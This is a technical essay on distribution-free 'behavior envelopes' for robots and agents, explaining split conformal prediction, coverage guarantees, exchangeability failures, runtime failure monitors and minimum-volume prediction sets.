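# Distribution-free behavior envelopes for agents: coverage guarantees when trajectory data are not exchangeable

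## What a behavior envelope promises

A behavior envelope is a set of trajectories that should contain an agent's next run with a stated probability, say 90 percent. Engineers build it from records of earlier runs. The probability can come from conformal prediction, a statistical technique from the late 1990s that needs no model of the agent. It does require past and future runs to be exchangeable, which means, roughly, that their order carries no information. Agents often violate this condition, which causes most of the difficulty with envelopes.

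For example, a delivery robot might drive from a depot to the same apartment building several times a day. Each drive takes a minute and the robot logs its position once a second, which produces a list of 60 positions. This list is a trajectory, the sequence of states or actions that an agent produces in one run. The run itself is an episode. An envelope for the next drive might be a tube around a predicted path, containing every trajectory that stays within 1.4 meters of the path at each of the 60 seconds. A drive that strays 2 meters from the path at second 41 exits the envelope, even if it stays within 1.4 meters at the other 59 seconds.

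Two different people may want this tube. One plans the route of another vehicle in the same yard and has to keep it clear of the robot. If the robot leaves the tube, the two vehicles may collide, but a tube that fills the whole yard is useless because it leaves the planner nowhere to drive. The problem is further complicated because the robot may brake or swerve in response to the planner's vehicle.

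The other person has to tell someone, such as a customer or a regulator, how the robot itself will behave, and then check that statement against the log. For this person, the miscoverage level α, the exit probability that the user accepts in advance, is also a false alarm rate. At α = 0.1, a robot in perfect order leaves the envelope on about one drive in ten. A drive that stays inside the envelope is not necessarily safe either. If the robot clipped the same flower bed on a third of its past drives, the envelope will very likely contain drives across the flower bed.

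### Split conformal prediction

Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik developed conformal prediction between 1996 and 1999, according to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022). Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik published one of the first papers, *Learning by Transduction*, in 1998. The method centers on a score for how atypical a data point is. This idea descends from work on random sequences by Andrey Kolmogorov, who had taught Vovk. Vovk and colleagues developed the most widely used version, split conformal prediction, with Harris Papadopoulos and Kostas Proedrou in 2002.

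1. Fit a predicted path on one batch of drives, by any method at all.
2. Choose a nonconformity score, a number for how far an observed trajectory lies from the prediction. Here it is the largest distance, over the 60 seconds, between the robot's position and the predicted one.
3. Score K further drives that played no part in the fitting. These held-out episodes are the calibration set.
4. Sort the K scores from smallest to largest and take the one with rank $k = \lceil (K+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold.
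5. The envelope is the set of all trajectories whose score is at most the threshold.

With K = 99 and α = 0.1, the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 1.4 meters, the tube has a radius of 1.4 meters, and nine of the 99 calibration drives lie outside it.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the joint distribution of the K calibration episodes and the next one stays the same when their order changes. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool, even though they are not independent.

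The proof takes a few lines. Write $S_1, \dots, S_K$ for the calibration scores and $S_{K+1}$ for the score of the next drive. If the K + 1 episodes are exchangeable then so are their scores, because the engineer fixed the scoring rule without looking at any of them. Suppose that no two scores are equal. Then the new score is as likely to be the smallest of the K + 1 as the second smallest, or the largest: each rank has probability 1/(K + 1). The new drive stays inside the envelope exactly when fewer than k calibration scores lie below its own, which is to say when its rank among all K + 1 scores is k or less. Hence

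$$P(\text{next trajectory stays inside}) = \frac{k}{K+1} \ge 1-\alpha .$$

For the 99 drives, this is 90/100, or exactly 0.9. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) show in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that, without ties, the coverage exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(K + 1). Ties can raise the coverage above that limit but cannot bring it below 1 − α.

The rank includes the "+1" because the new drive counts as one of the runs in the shuffle. Using the plain 90 percent point of 1,000 scores, the 900th, gives a coverage of 900/1001, slightly below 90 percent. The difference matters more when data are scarce. With eight drives and α = 0.1, the formula gives the ninth smallest of eight scores, which does not exist, so the threshold is infinite and the envelope contains every possible trajectory. The minimum is nine drives for α = 0.1, 99 for α = 0.01 and 999 for α = 0.001. At each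 of these minimums, the worst calibration drive alone determines the size of the envelope.

A poor predicted path still yields 90 percent coverage, but with a wide tube. The guarantee does require fitting and calibrating the path on different drives. A path fitted to the calibration drives lies unusually close to them, so their scores are too small and the tube is too narrow for the next drive. Full conformal prediction, an older variant, uses all the data for both purposes, but it has to refit the predictor for every candidate outcome, which takes a lot of computation even when the outcome is a single number.

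### What the 90 percent averages over

The probability in the proof is over both the 99 calibration drives and the new drive. If a thousand operators each built a tube from their own 99 calibration drives and tested it on one new drive, about 900 of the new drives would stay inside their tubes. But an operator usually calibrates once and uses the same tube for months, so they would rather know the coverage of that tube.

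This second quantity, coverage given the calibration set in hand, varies from one calibration set to the next. Researchers often call it training-conditional coverage, as in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022). If the drives are independent with a common distribution and the scores have no ties, it follows exactly a Beta(k, K + 1 − k) distribution. To see why, let F be the distribution function of the score. The tube's coverage is then F(threshold), the share of all future drives that score no higher than the threshold. Applying F to the calibration scores turns them into K independent uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, so the coverage is the kth smallest of these numbers, which has that Beta distribution. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, distinguished eight notions of conditional validity and found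 that split conformal prediction, which he calls "inductive", achieves the training-conditional kind without modification.

For K = 1000 and α = 0.1, the rank is 901 and coverage follows a Beta(901, 100) distribution, with a mean of about 0.900 and a standard deviation of about 0.0095. Angelopoulos and Bates therefore recommend about 1,000 calibration points, which typically give coverage between 0.88 and 0.92. For the operator with 99 drives, the distribution is Beta(90, 10), with a standard deviation of 0.03, and about 6 percent of such calibration sets produce a tube with coverage below 0.85. The original guarantee still holds because it applies to average coverage across calibration sets, and luckier operators get wider tubes with higher coverage.

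An operator can guard against an unlucky calibration sample by using a higher rank. To be 95 percent confident that the tube covers at least 0.9 of future drives, the operator needs the 95th smallest of 99 scores instead of the 90th under the Beta law, or the 916th of 1,000 instead of the 901st. Angelopoulos and colleagues also give a simpler but rather loose upper bound of $e^{-2K\Delta^2}$ on the chance that coverage falls short of 1 − α by Δ or more. For K = 1000 and Δ = 0.02, this bound is 45 percent, while the Beta law gives about 2 percent.

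Exchangeability alone does not ensure that coverage stays near the target level for a given calibration set. Suppose we shuffle a fixed pool of 100 drives with 100 different scores, calibrate on the first 99 and test on the last. The averaged guarantee holds, but the first 99 drives determine which one remains, so the coverage given the calibration set is 1 in 90 percent of shuffles and 0 in the other 10 percent. The choice of method also matters. For full conformal prediction, Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a contrived score under which, even with independent data, the coverage given the data in hand is exactly zero with probability close to α.

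Whole-trajectory coverage, meaning coverage of all time steps of an episode at once, is a stronger property than coverage at each time step separately. An engineer could calibrate 60 separate regions, one per second, each with 90 percent coverage. If exits at different seconds were independent, the chance that a drive stays inside all 60 would be $0.9^{60}$, about 0.2 percent. Real exits cluster, because a robot that is off the path at second 30 is usually still off it at second 31, so the true chance will be higher, but the per-second guarantee does not determine it. The tube has whole-trajectory coverage because its score is the worst distance over the drive. Other ways of combining the seconds give envelopes of other shapes.

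Long-run coverage is the fraction of rounds covered over a long period. With a fixed tube and independent drives, it settles at that tube's coverage, which might be 0.87. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, prove that a method which adjusts its sets after every round reaches the target frequency whatever process generates the data. This result does not guarantee coverage in any single round. For example, a rule that issues the trivial envelope in the first nine of every ten rounds and an empty set in the tenth has a long-run coverage of exactly 0.9.

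### Coverage in a given situation

The most tempting promise is coverage given the starting situation, such as the weather, the load and the battery charge as the robot leaves the depot. Average coverage can hide failures in particular situations. Angelopoulos and Bates give an example in which prediction sets always cover a group that makes up 90 percent of the population and never cover the other 10 percent, so overall coverage is 90 percent. Similarly, if one drive in ten is in the rain, a tube could hold on every dry drive, fail on every wet one, and still meet a 90 percent specification.

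When a situation varies continuously, as the exact weight of the parcel does, no method can guarantee 90 percent coverage at every value and for every distribution of episodes unless its envelopes are uninformative. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès, Ramdas and colleagues, 2019) credits this result to Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014). The proof in Angelopoulos and colleagues uses the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

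Let P be the true distribution of episodes, each consisting of a situation and a trajectory. Let x be a parcel weight that has probability zero under P, as any exact weight does, and let y be any trajectory, even an absurd one that puts the robot on the roof. Let P′ be a second distribution that produces an episode from P with probability 1 − ε, and the weight x together with the trajectory y with probability ε. Under P′, a parcel of weight x always goes with the trajectory y. The method has to work for P′ too, so its envelope at x must contain y with probability at least 1 − α.

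But P′ is hard to distinguish from P, because the total variation distance between them is at most ε for one episode and at most nε for the n episodes the method learns from. So under the true P, the envelope at x contains y with probability at least 1 − α − nε. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, this probability is at least 1 − α. The argument holds for any y, so every trajectory, including the one involving the roof, lies in the envelope at x with at least that probability.

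Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026) show in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* that the expected volume of the envelope at x must therefore be at least 1 − α times that of the whole space of trajectories, and infinite if the space has infinite volume. A method that ignores the data, returning the whole space with probability 1 − α and nothing otherwise, attains this bound. The result holds for every P under which the situation is continuously distributed, including the simplest. No method can therefore give tight envelopes for well-behaved robots and uninformative ones only for strange robots.

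There are two ways to weaken the requirement. One is to assume that behavior changes smoothly with the situation, so that coverage at each value can become approximately right as the data grow. The other is to group situations into a few kinds, chosen in advance, and calibrate each kind separately. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this gives coverage of at least 1 − α within each kind, under exchangeability alone. Each kind needs enough calibration data of its own. If ten of the 99 calibration drives were wet, the threshold for wet drives is the largest of ten scores, and with eight wet drives the wet envelope is trivial. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists other remedies that researchers have tried, including reweighting the calibration samples and training adaptive scores. These have improved coverage across situations in practice, but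 the impossibility result still applies to them.

### How agent data break exchangeability

All of this assumed that the next drive is exchangeable with the calibration drives. Total variation distance gives a rough idea of how much a violation can weaken the guarantee. If the joint distribution of the K + 1 episodes lies within distance d of some exchangeable distribution, the exit probability can exceed α by at most d. The engineer doesn't know d, so has to make some assumption in its place. For agents, violations commonly come from three sources.

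The first is dependence within a record. The robot's position at second 31 is close to its position at second 30, so the 60 positions of one drive count as far fewer than 60 separate calibration points. Angelopoulos and Bates describe the same problem with temperature readings, where the weather makes neighboring readings correlated. Treating each whole episode as one data point solves this problem if there are many episodes. A patrol robot that never returns to a depot produces a single endless record, so there are no separate episodes to shuffle.

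The second is drift, a change over time in the distribution of trajectories. For example, tires wear, leaves fall on the path, or someone installs a software update. Gibbs and Candès give the example of markets that shift after new legislation. In their data on Fannie Mae's share price, a method that never adjusted its target level failed to cover the stock's volatility during the 2008 financial crisis. Similarly, a tube calibrated correctly in June can fail in November.

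The third is feedback, where the agent's actions or the use of the envelope change the data. When the planner avoids the tube, the robot has more open space in the yard than it had during calibration, and it may drive faster and cut corners. The evaluator can also bias the data, for example if a supervisor halts the robot whenever it leaves the tube and deletes the halted drives from the log. Next month's calibration set then contains only drives that stayed inside, and the new tube is narrower than the last, although the robot has not become more predictable.

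## Calibrating an envelope from repeated episodes

An envelope is easiest to calibrate when an agent repeats one task many times under a fixed policy, the possibly random rule it uses to choose its actions. Suppose the delivery robot makes 99 drives with the same software in similar conditions, and no drive affects the next. The drives are then independent draws from one distribution, and therefore exchangeable.

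The positions within a drive may depend on each other in any way, because the nonconformity score reduces the whole drive to a single number and the rank argument uses only these numbers. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which describes a monitor for two-armed robots, relies on the same fact. The drawback is that 99 drives containing 5,940 positions count as only 99 data points.

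### Splitting α over the steps

To cover all T steps of an episode at once, an engineer can calibrate each step separately and divide the permitted exit probability among them. Each step gets its own threshold at level α/T instead of α. The chance of an exit somewhere is at most the sum of the chances at the individual steps:

$$P(\text{exit at some step}) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} P(\text{exit at step } t) \le T \cdot \frac{\alpha}{T} = \alpha .$$

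Statisticians call this a union bound, or a Bonferroni correction. It holds for any dependence between the steps.

In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023) steer a robot or a car past pedestrians. A neural network forecasts where the pedestrians will walk, and conformal prediction puts a circle around each forecast position. The planner looks for a route that keeps a safety distance from the circles, carries out only the first step, then forecasts and plans again. If it finds an admissible route at every step, the vehicle keeps the safety distance from the pedestrians for the whole mission with probability at least 1 − α. The proof needs only the T one-step-ahead circles in a mission, each of which fails with probability at most α/T.

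The theorem assumes that the calibration trajectories are independent draws from the distribution the pedestrians will follow during the mission, and that the vehicle's movements do not change this distribution. The paper treats the second assumption as approximately true for a car that drives cautiously, but pedestrians do step aside for cars.

Their first experiment used a simulator with three pedestrians, 20 time steps of an eighth of a second each, 2,000 calibration trajectories and α = 0.05. Of 500 test trajectories, 498 (99.6 percent) stayed inside their regions at every step, while the theorem guarantees at least 95 percent.

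In the second experiment, a simulated car crossed an intersection with four pedestrians and replanned every half second for 30 seconds, or 60 steps. Dividing α by 60 would have made each radius the largest of the 1,500 calibration errors. Because they had few trajectories, the authors divided by 30 instead, so the union bound gives only a 90 percent guarantee for the full crossing. The car came too close to a pedestrian in one of 100 runs. This result is encouraging but isn't a strict test of the theorem, since the authors also allowed the planner to relax its constraints and used the smallest circle they had found for each look-ahead time.

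Splitting α evenly across T steps needs a lot of data, because a finite threshold at level α/T requires at least T/α − 1 calibration episodes. For T = 20 and α = 0.1, the minimum is 199 episodes, and with exactly that many, the largest error at each step sets the radius for that step.

Splitting may also cover far more than the user asked for. If exits at the 20 steps were independent, each with probability 0.005, the chance of at least one exit would be 9.5 percent, and splitting would add almost no excess coverage. If a robot that is outside at one step were outside at all of them, the chance would be 0.5 percent. The result of 498 out of 500 suggests that the pedestrians were closer to the second case.

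### Calibrating the worst step

The alternative is to score each episode by its largest error over all steps, as in the robot's tube, and calibrate that score at level α. This requires no union bound. *Conformalized Kalman Filters for State Estimation with Trustworthy Confidence Regions* (2026) proves both this guarantee and the union-bound one in a few lines each. For α = 0.1, the maximum score needs at least nine calibration episodes, whether they have 20 steps or 2,000.

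A plain maximum treats a one-meter error at second 1 the same as a one-meter error at second 60. Suppose the robot always leaves from the same dock and is never more than 5 centimeters off the path after one second, while errors near 1.4 meters are common at the end. The last seconds then determine nearly every score, and the tube has a radius of 1.4 meters even at second 1, 28 times what the robot needs there. This needlessly reduces the space available to the planner near the dock. The effect on evaluation is worse, because a robot with a jammed wheel that veers half a meter to one side as it leaves the dock still counts as inside the tube.

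The remedy is to divide the error $e_t$ at each step by a scale $\sigma_t$ that reflects how large errors at that step usually are:

$$S = \max_{t} \frac{e_t}{\sigma_t}, \qquad \text{radius at step } t = q\,\sigma_t ,$$

where q is the threshold. With scales of 4 centimeters at second 1 and 1.2 meters at second 60, a threshold of 1.25 gives radii of 5 centimeters and 1.5 meters. The end of the tube is a little wider than before because early errors now account for some of the permitted exits.

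Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, find the scales by optimization. They give each step a weight $w_t = 1/\sigma_t$ and choose the weights that minimize the threshold on a first batch of episodes. The weights must sum to 1, since otherwise setting them all to zero would make every score zero.

The maximum and the threshold both make this problem awkward for a solver. Replacing the maximum with the requirement that each score be at least as large as every weighted error provably leaves the optimal value unchanged. The threshold, a quantile of the scores, can be expressed through the optimality conditions of a small linear program. Some of these conditions require the product of two variables to be zero, which makes the whole problem a linear complementarity program. Solving it took 0.2 seconds on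 average for 50 trajectories of 20 steps.

The radius at step $t$ is $q/w_t$ and the weights add up to 1, so the reciprocals of the radii add up to $1/q$. Minimizing $q$ therefore minimizes the harmonic mean of the radii, which depends mostly on the small ones. A planner who cares about the area of the late regions may prefer weights that don't minimize $q$.

On simulated pedestrians, with α = 0.05 and 100 random divisions of the data, the scaled maximum covered 95.6 percent of trajectories on average and splitting covered 99.5 percent. For forecasts of a simulated fighter jet's altitude, the figures were 95.3 and 99.3 percent. The scaled maximum gave smaller regions in both cases. The authors attribute the larger reduction for pedestrians to longer-tailed errors, which increase the extreme quantiles that splitting uses.

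*Signal Temporal Logic Control Synthesis among Uncontrollable Dynamic Agents with Conformal Prediction* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) skips the optimization and sets each scale to the largest error at that step in the training data. It reports regions of similar size with less computation. Training errors are often smaller than errors on new data, but the guarantee still holds because the calibration episodes correct for this.

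### Why the scales need their own data

The scales, like the predicted path, must come from episodes that are not used to set the threshold. Suppose an engineer sets $\sigma_t$ to the largest error at second t among the 99 calibration drives. No calibration drive can then score above 1. If errors at different seconds were independent, about 45 of the 99 drives would have the largest error for at least one second and so score exactly 1. The 90th smallest score, which is the threshold for α = 0.1, would then also be 1. A new drive would exceed $\sigma_t$ at any given second with probability 1/100, so it would do so at least once in 60 seconds with probability $1 - 0.99^{60}$, or about 45 percent, instead of the promised 10 percent.

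The error is usually smaller in practice, because real errors cluster and scales based on averages distort less than scales based on maxima, but the stated α still does not include it. *Foresight* (2026), a failure detector for robot arms, computes the average course of its score from the same successful runs that set its threshold. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) describes a similar detector but uses one part of the calibration runs to compute the average course and the other to find the largest deviation from it.

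Dividing the calibration episodes between the scales and the threshold makes coverage more variable, because fewer episodes remain for the threshold. Cleaveland and colleagues had 1,000 calibration episodes for the fighter jet. When they used 400 of them for the scales instead of 100, the regions became slightly smaller, but the standard deviation of coverage rose from 0.77 to 0.95 percentage points.

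### Updated forecasts and several agents

A planner that sees where a pedestrian is at step 10 can forecast step 20 better than it could at the start. Lindemann and colleagues' guarantee for updated forecasts covers only one step ahead. *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (Stamouli, Lindemann and Pappas, 2024) covers every forecast for every later step at once. An episode of 20 steps has 20 forecasts made at the start, 19 made one step later, and so on, for a total of 210. Each forecast's error is scaled separately, and the episode's score is the largest of the 210 scaled errors. With one score per episode, α = 0.1 still requires at least nine episodes, whereas splitting α equally over the 210 forecasts would require at least 2,099.

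With probability at least 1 − α, all these regions hold simultaneously. The pedestrian's position at step 20 then lies in the intersection of all the regions the planner computed for step 20. The planner only has to avoid this intersection, which can shrink during the episode but never grow, so a route that was admissible at the start remains admissible. In one simulated run, Lindemann and colleagues' planner, which uses only the latest regions, classified its destination as safe at the start and unsafe two steps later, and had no admissible route left.

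In the same study, with a coverage target of 90 percent, the new regions contained 973 of 1,000 test trajectories and the regions from splitting contained 984. The authors conclude that the new regions are tighter. But 973 is surprisingly high, because with 610 calibration trajectories and no ties, coverage should be close to 90 percent, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. Perhaps the test trajectories were easier to predict than the calibration ones, in which case the two sets were not exchangeable.

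All these probabilities are assessed at the start of the episode. If a pedestrian is already near the edge of a region at step 10, the chance of an exit in the remaining steps may be well above α.

The method extends to several agents by taking the largest scaled error over all agents as well as all steps. Yu and colleagues do this with a separate scale for each agent at each step, so that one erratic cyclist does not widen the regions around everyone else. Each scene counts as one episode, so the agents in it may influence each other in any way. For three agents, 20 steps and α = 0.1, this needs nine calibration scenes, compared with 599 if α were split evenly across the 60 agent-step pairs.

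### Episodes of unequal length

Some drives take 50 seconds and others 70, but a maximum can be taken over any number of steps, as long as each step has a scale. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands* (2025) uses such a scaled maximum for trajectories whose observation times are random and differ from case to case.

Many failure detectors for robots, such as the one in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, instead align all episodes by time step and extend the short ones by repeating their last value. Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object to this in *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* because successful runs end when the task is complete, while failing runs continue until the time limit. In one of their settings, successful runs lasted 15.5 decision steps on average, and the longest of 50 successful calibration runs lasted about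 38. Failing runs lasted up to 52 steps, and 53 percent of them outlasted every calibration run. After about step 38, the threshold depends only on copied values.

The paper argues that exchangeability fails there, which seems too strong for successful runs. If the common length is fixed in advance, a new successful run gets the same extension as the calibration runs, and the rank argument still applies to the extended runs. But failures late in the run become harder to recognize, because the threshold there reflects no real behavior. A partial remedy is to treat length as part of the trajectory and raise an alarm when a run outlasts all 50 calibration runs. A new successful run does so with probability at most 1/51, so this alarm adds at most 2 percentage points to the exit probability.

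Rao and colleagues avoid the common clock by calibrating one number per run, the peak of a running sum. At each step, they add the uncertainty score minus its normal level, and they reset the sum to zero whenever it would become negative. With 50 runs and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 46th smallest peak. Because the normal level is estimated from the same 50 runs, the guarantee is again only approximate, although a couple of fitted numbers should distort it little.

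### Motion between samples

The robot logs its position once a second, so it could leave the tube at second 30.2 and return by second 30.8 unrecorded. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Continuous-Time Trajectories under Random Sampling* (Alvarez, Sesia and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap with a bound on speed.

Let $r_k$ be the radius of the region at sampling time $t_k$, and let L be the highest speed the robot can reach. If the robot is inside the region at time $t_k$, then at a later time t it is within

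$$r_k + L\,(t - t_k)$$

of the position predicted for $t_k$. The same reasoning applies backward from the next sample: the robot must be within $r_{k+1} + L\,(t_{k+1} - t)$ of the position predicted for $t_{k+1}$. The region at time t is the intersection of these two circles. For a robot with a speed limiter set to 1.5 meters per second and a tube of 1.4 meters, both circles have a radius of 2.15 meters halfway between two samples.

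Using a known speed limit does not reduce coverage, because the limit always holds. More frequent readings tighten the regions. At ten readings a second, the margin added halfway between samples falls from 75 centimeters to 7.5. Calibrating with the maximum score still takes only nine drives for these 600 steps, whereas splitting the error rate across the steps would take 5,999.

An engineer who doesn't know the speed limit has to estimate it, and any log underestimates the top speed because it shows only average speeds between readings. Alvarez and colleagues compare the top speeds in a dense log and a sparse log of each calibration episode. They assume that the dense log's shortfall from the true top speed tends to be smaller than the difference between the two logs. Their estimate adds a high quantile of this difference to a high quantile of the top speeds in the dense logs. The exit probability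 is then at most the α for the regions plus the α for the speed estimate. No one can check the assumption directly, because the true top speed is unobservable. But they prove that, for smooth motion, the shortfall eventually becomes smaller than the difference as the dense log gets denser.

A test of this method on simulated motion used 200 calibration trajectories and a coverage target of 90 percent. The allowed error of 10 percent was split evenly between the regions and the speed estimate. Average coverage was 95 percent. The estimated speeds were always high enough, so the 5 percent allowed for errors in speed went unused.

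Sampling times may also be random and unknown in advance, for example when a radio link loses messages. For this case, one of the paper's methods scores each calibration episode by the largest distance the agent could have been from the prediction, given the episode's samples and the speed bound. The resulting envelope holds at all times, but it is wide when samples are sparse.

### Raising an alarm at the moment of exit

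Because a drive's score is its maximum scaled error, the evaluator of the delivery robot can detect an exit from the envelope as soon as it happens. If the scaled error exceeds the threshold at second 12, the score of the whole drive will exceed it too, whatever happens in the remaining 48 seconds. An alarm at the first crossing therefore goes off in exactly those drives that leave the envelope. For a drive that is exchangeable with the calibration drives, the probability of any alarm is at most α, even though the monitor checks 60 times.

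If the score were the average error, it could be high at second 12 and acceptable by the end, so an alarm could go off during a drive whose final score is normal.

Stopping the robot at the first alarm doesn't invalidate the guarantee for that drive, because until then the robot has behaved as it would have without the monitor. The limit α on the probability of a false alarm applies to each drive separately, so at 20 drives a day and α = 0.1, the evaluator should expect up to two false alarms a day on average.

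Several detectors for robot policies work this way, with successful runs as the ordinary episodes. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a threshold based on the maximum score in each run and calls it simple but conservative. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) uses a threshold that varies over the run and has only an upper limit, because low scores are not a concern.

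Not every stated guarantee is exact. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) leaves out the "+1" in the rank and therefore calls its error rate approximate. With 50 calibration runs and α = 0.1, this means using the 45th score instead of the 46th, which lowers coverage from 90.2 to 88.2 percent. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* states a false alarm rate of at most α, but it averages the thresholds from 32 random halves of its calibration set, and the rank argument does not extend to such an average.

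The limit on false alarms also doesn't guarantee that the monitor will catch any particular share of failures. Rao and colleagues tested their detector on π0.5, a robot control model, at a target false alarm rate of 10 percent. It caught 85 percent of the failures in simulated tabletop tasks, but only 49 percent in simulated kitchens. One of the failures it missed was a run in which the robot confidently turned on the wrong burner.

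## Choosing the smallest envelope

The guarantees so far limit how often trajectories leave an envelope, but not how large the envelope is. The trivial envelope, which contains every possible trajectory, meets any coverage target, so *Prediction Sets and Conformal Inference with Interval Outcomes* (Liu, de Paula and Tamer, 2026) calls the coverage requirement vacuous on its own. Adding an upper limit on coverage doesn't help. *On Volume Minimization in Conformal Regression* (Le Bars and Humbert, 2025) points out that the method from the first section, which randomly returns either the trivial envelope or an empty one, can have a coverage of exactly 1 − α.

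The smallest envelope that still has the required coverage is best for both the delivery robot's planner and its evaluator. Statisticians usually measure an envelope's size by its volume.

### The minimum-volume set

A trajectory of two steps, with one number per step, is a point in the plane, and the volume of an envelope is its area. The robot's 60 positions, with two coordinates each, form a point in a space of 120 dimensions. The minimum-volume set is the solution of

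$$\min_{C}\ \mathrm{vol}(C) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(C) \ge 1-\alpha .$$

If the trajectories have a density p, the smallest envelope is the region where the density exceeds a cutoff, $C^* = \{y : p(y) > t\}$, with t chosen so that the region has probability 1 − α. (This assumes that the density does not equal t throughout some region.) For any other set B with the required probability, the part of C* that B leaves out has density above t, while anything B adds has density of at most t. B must therefore add at least as much volume as it leaves out to make up the lost probability.

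This idea developed separately from conformal prediction. Liu and colleagues trace it to work on density regions by Wolfgang Polonik (1995) and others. Clayton Scott and Robert Nowak studied the minimum-volume problem in 2005, and Le Bars and Humbert follow them in searching only a limited class of sets. Jing Lei, James Robins and Larry Wasserman combined the two lines of work in 2013 by estimating the density from data and using conformal prediction to set the cutoff. According to Le Bars and Humbert, this approach's results on size mostly hold only as the amount of data approaches infinity.

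### Two steps and two routes

Suppose an episode has two steps whose errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 at the first step and 3 at the second. Three envelopes with 90 percent coverage compare as follows.

| Envelope | Largest error allowed at step 1 | Largest error allowed at step 2 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unscaled box | 4.93 | 4.93 | 97 |
| Scaled box | 1.95 | 5.85 | 46 |
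| Ellipse | 2.15 | 6.44 | 43 |

The unscaled box allows the same error at both steps, so it is far too wide at the first step. Scaling each step by its standard deviation, as in the previous section, halves the area. The ellipse is the minimum-volume set because the density of these errors is constant along ellipses. It cuts off the corners, where both errors are large, which reduces the area by another 5 percent.

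The ellipse saves much more area when errors are correlated, as they are for successive positions of a robot. With a correlation of 0.9, its area would fall to about 19. No box could have an area below 32, because each side must contain 90 percent of the errors at its own step.

The smallest envelope sometimes consists of separate pieces. Suppose a fountain stands in the yard, and the robot passes it on the left on half of its drives and on the right on the other half. If the predicted path is the average of past drives, it runs through the fountain. Halfway through a drive, the robot's sideways position is normally distributed around a point 5 meters to the left or right of the fountain's center, with a standard deviation of half a meter. The smallest set with 90 percent coverage consists of two strips, each 1.6 meters wide. The smallest connected set with that coverage has to include the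 space between them and is 11.3 meters wide.

Changing the threshold cannot fix this, because a score that measures distance from one path always produces a tube around that path. Kiyani, Pappas and Hassani (2024), in *Length Optimization in Conformal Prediction*, note more generally that a fixed score may be unable to represent high-density regions, even if the threshold varies with the situation.

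Minimizing volume can also exclude less common routes. If the robot passes on the right only once in 20 drives, the smallest 90 percent set is a single strip on the left, 1.9 meters wide, and every drive on the right counts as an exit. The coverage is correct, but a planner who parks a vehicle on the right will block a route that the robot regularly takes.

### What fitting and calibration each guarantee

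These examples assumed a known distribution. With real data, an engineer has to fit the set to recorded drives, and a set that contains 90 percent of those will usually contain a smaller share of new ones. In the extreme case, the smallest set containing 90 of 100 recorded drives is 90 isolated points, which have zero volume and will never contain a new drive. Restricting the search to ellipses, for example, reduces this overfitting but doesn't eliminate it.

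Exact coverage therefore requires calibration on fresh episodes, as it did for the predicted path. The nonconformity score is the factor by which the engineer would have to scale the fitted shape for its edge to pass through the observed trajectory.

Calibration guarantees coverage but adjusts only this factor, so it cannot fix a bad shape. In the two-step example, an engineer who starts from a square gets a square with an area of about 97, no matter how many calibration episodes there are.

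Le Bars and Humbert analyze this division of labor for outcomes that are a single number. Once the prediction is fixed, split conformal prediction chooses the shortest interval around it that contains the required share of the calibration data (slightly more than 1 − α). They bound how much longer this interval can be than the ideal one when the calibration data are independent. With 1,000 calibration points and α = 0.1, the bound guarantees with 95 percent confidence that the interval is no longer than the ideal interval for 94.4 percent coverage around the same prediction. If the errors are normal, that is at most 16 percent longer than the ideal 90 percent interval. With 99 points, the bound is useless because the corresponding coverage exceeds 100 percent.

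The prediction also affects the size. Minimizing the average squared error is the usual way to fit it, but Le Bars and Humbert show that this doesn't generally give the shortest intervals. Suppose the robot's delay follows an exponential distribution with a mean of one minute. An interval centered on the mean must be 2.6 minutes long to reach 90 percent coverage, and part of it covers negative delays, which can't occur. The shortest interval runs from 0 to 2.3 minutes. Le Bars and Humbert propose choosing the prediction that minimizes the 90 percent quantile of the absolute error, since this quantile determines the interval's length.

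### Why no method is best for every distribution

Gao, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Volume Optimality in Conformal Prediction with Structured Prediction Sets*, prove that no method with guaranteed coverage can produce a set close to the smallest possible for every distribution. For any such method and any ε between 0 and α, there is a distribution for which the expected volume of the method's set is at least that of the smallest set with coverage 1 − α + ε. Since ε can be close to α, the method's set may be, on average, no smaller than the smallest set with nearly full coverage.

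A method that guarantees coverage for every distribution must sometimes return sets far larger than necessary. If an outcome is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, sets with 90 percent coverage must have an expected length of at least 0.9. Suppose instead that the outcome falls only inside a billion tiny intervals, scattered at random between 0 and 1, with a total length of 0.001. A thousand observations will almost certainly land in a thousand different intervals, so they look just like uniform data. For at least one such arrangement, the method's sets are therefore still about 0.9 long on average, although a set of length 0.001 would contain every outcome.

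This doesn't contradict the optimality theorem of Tibshirani and colleagues. They show that for any one distribution, the valid method with the smallest expected volume is a conformal method whose score is the inverse of the density. But an engineer would have to know the density to compute that score. All known results on volume optimality for standard conformal prediction assume more than exchangeability, according to *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025).

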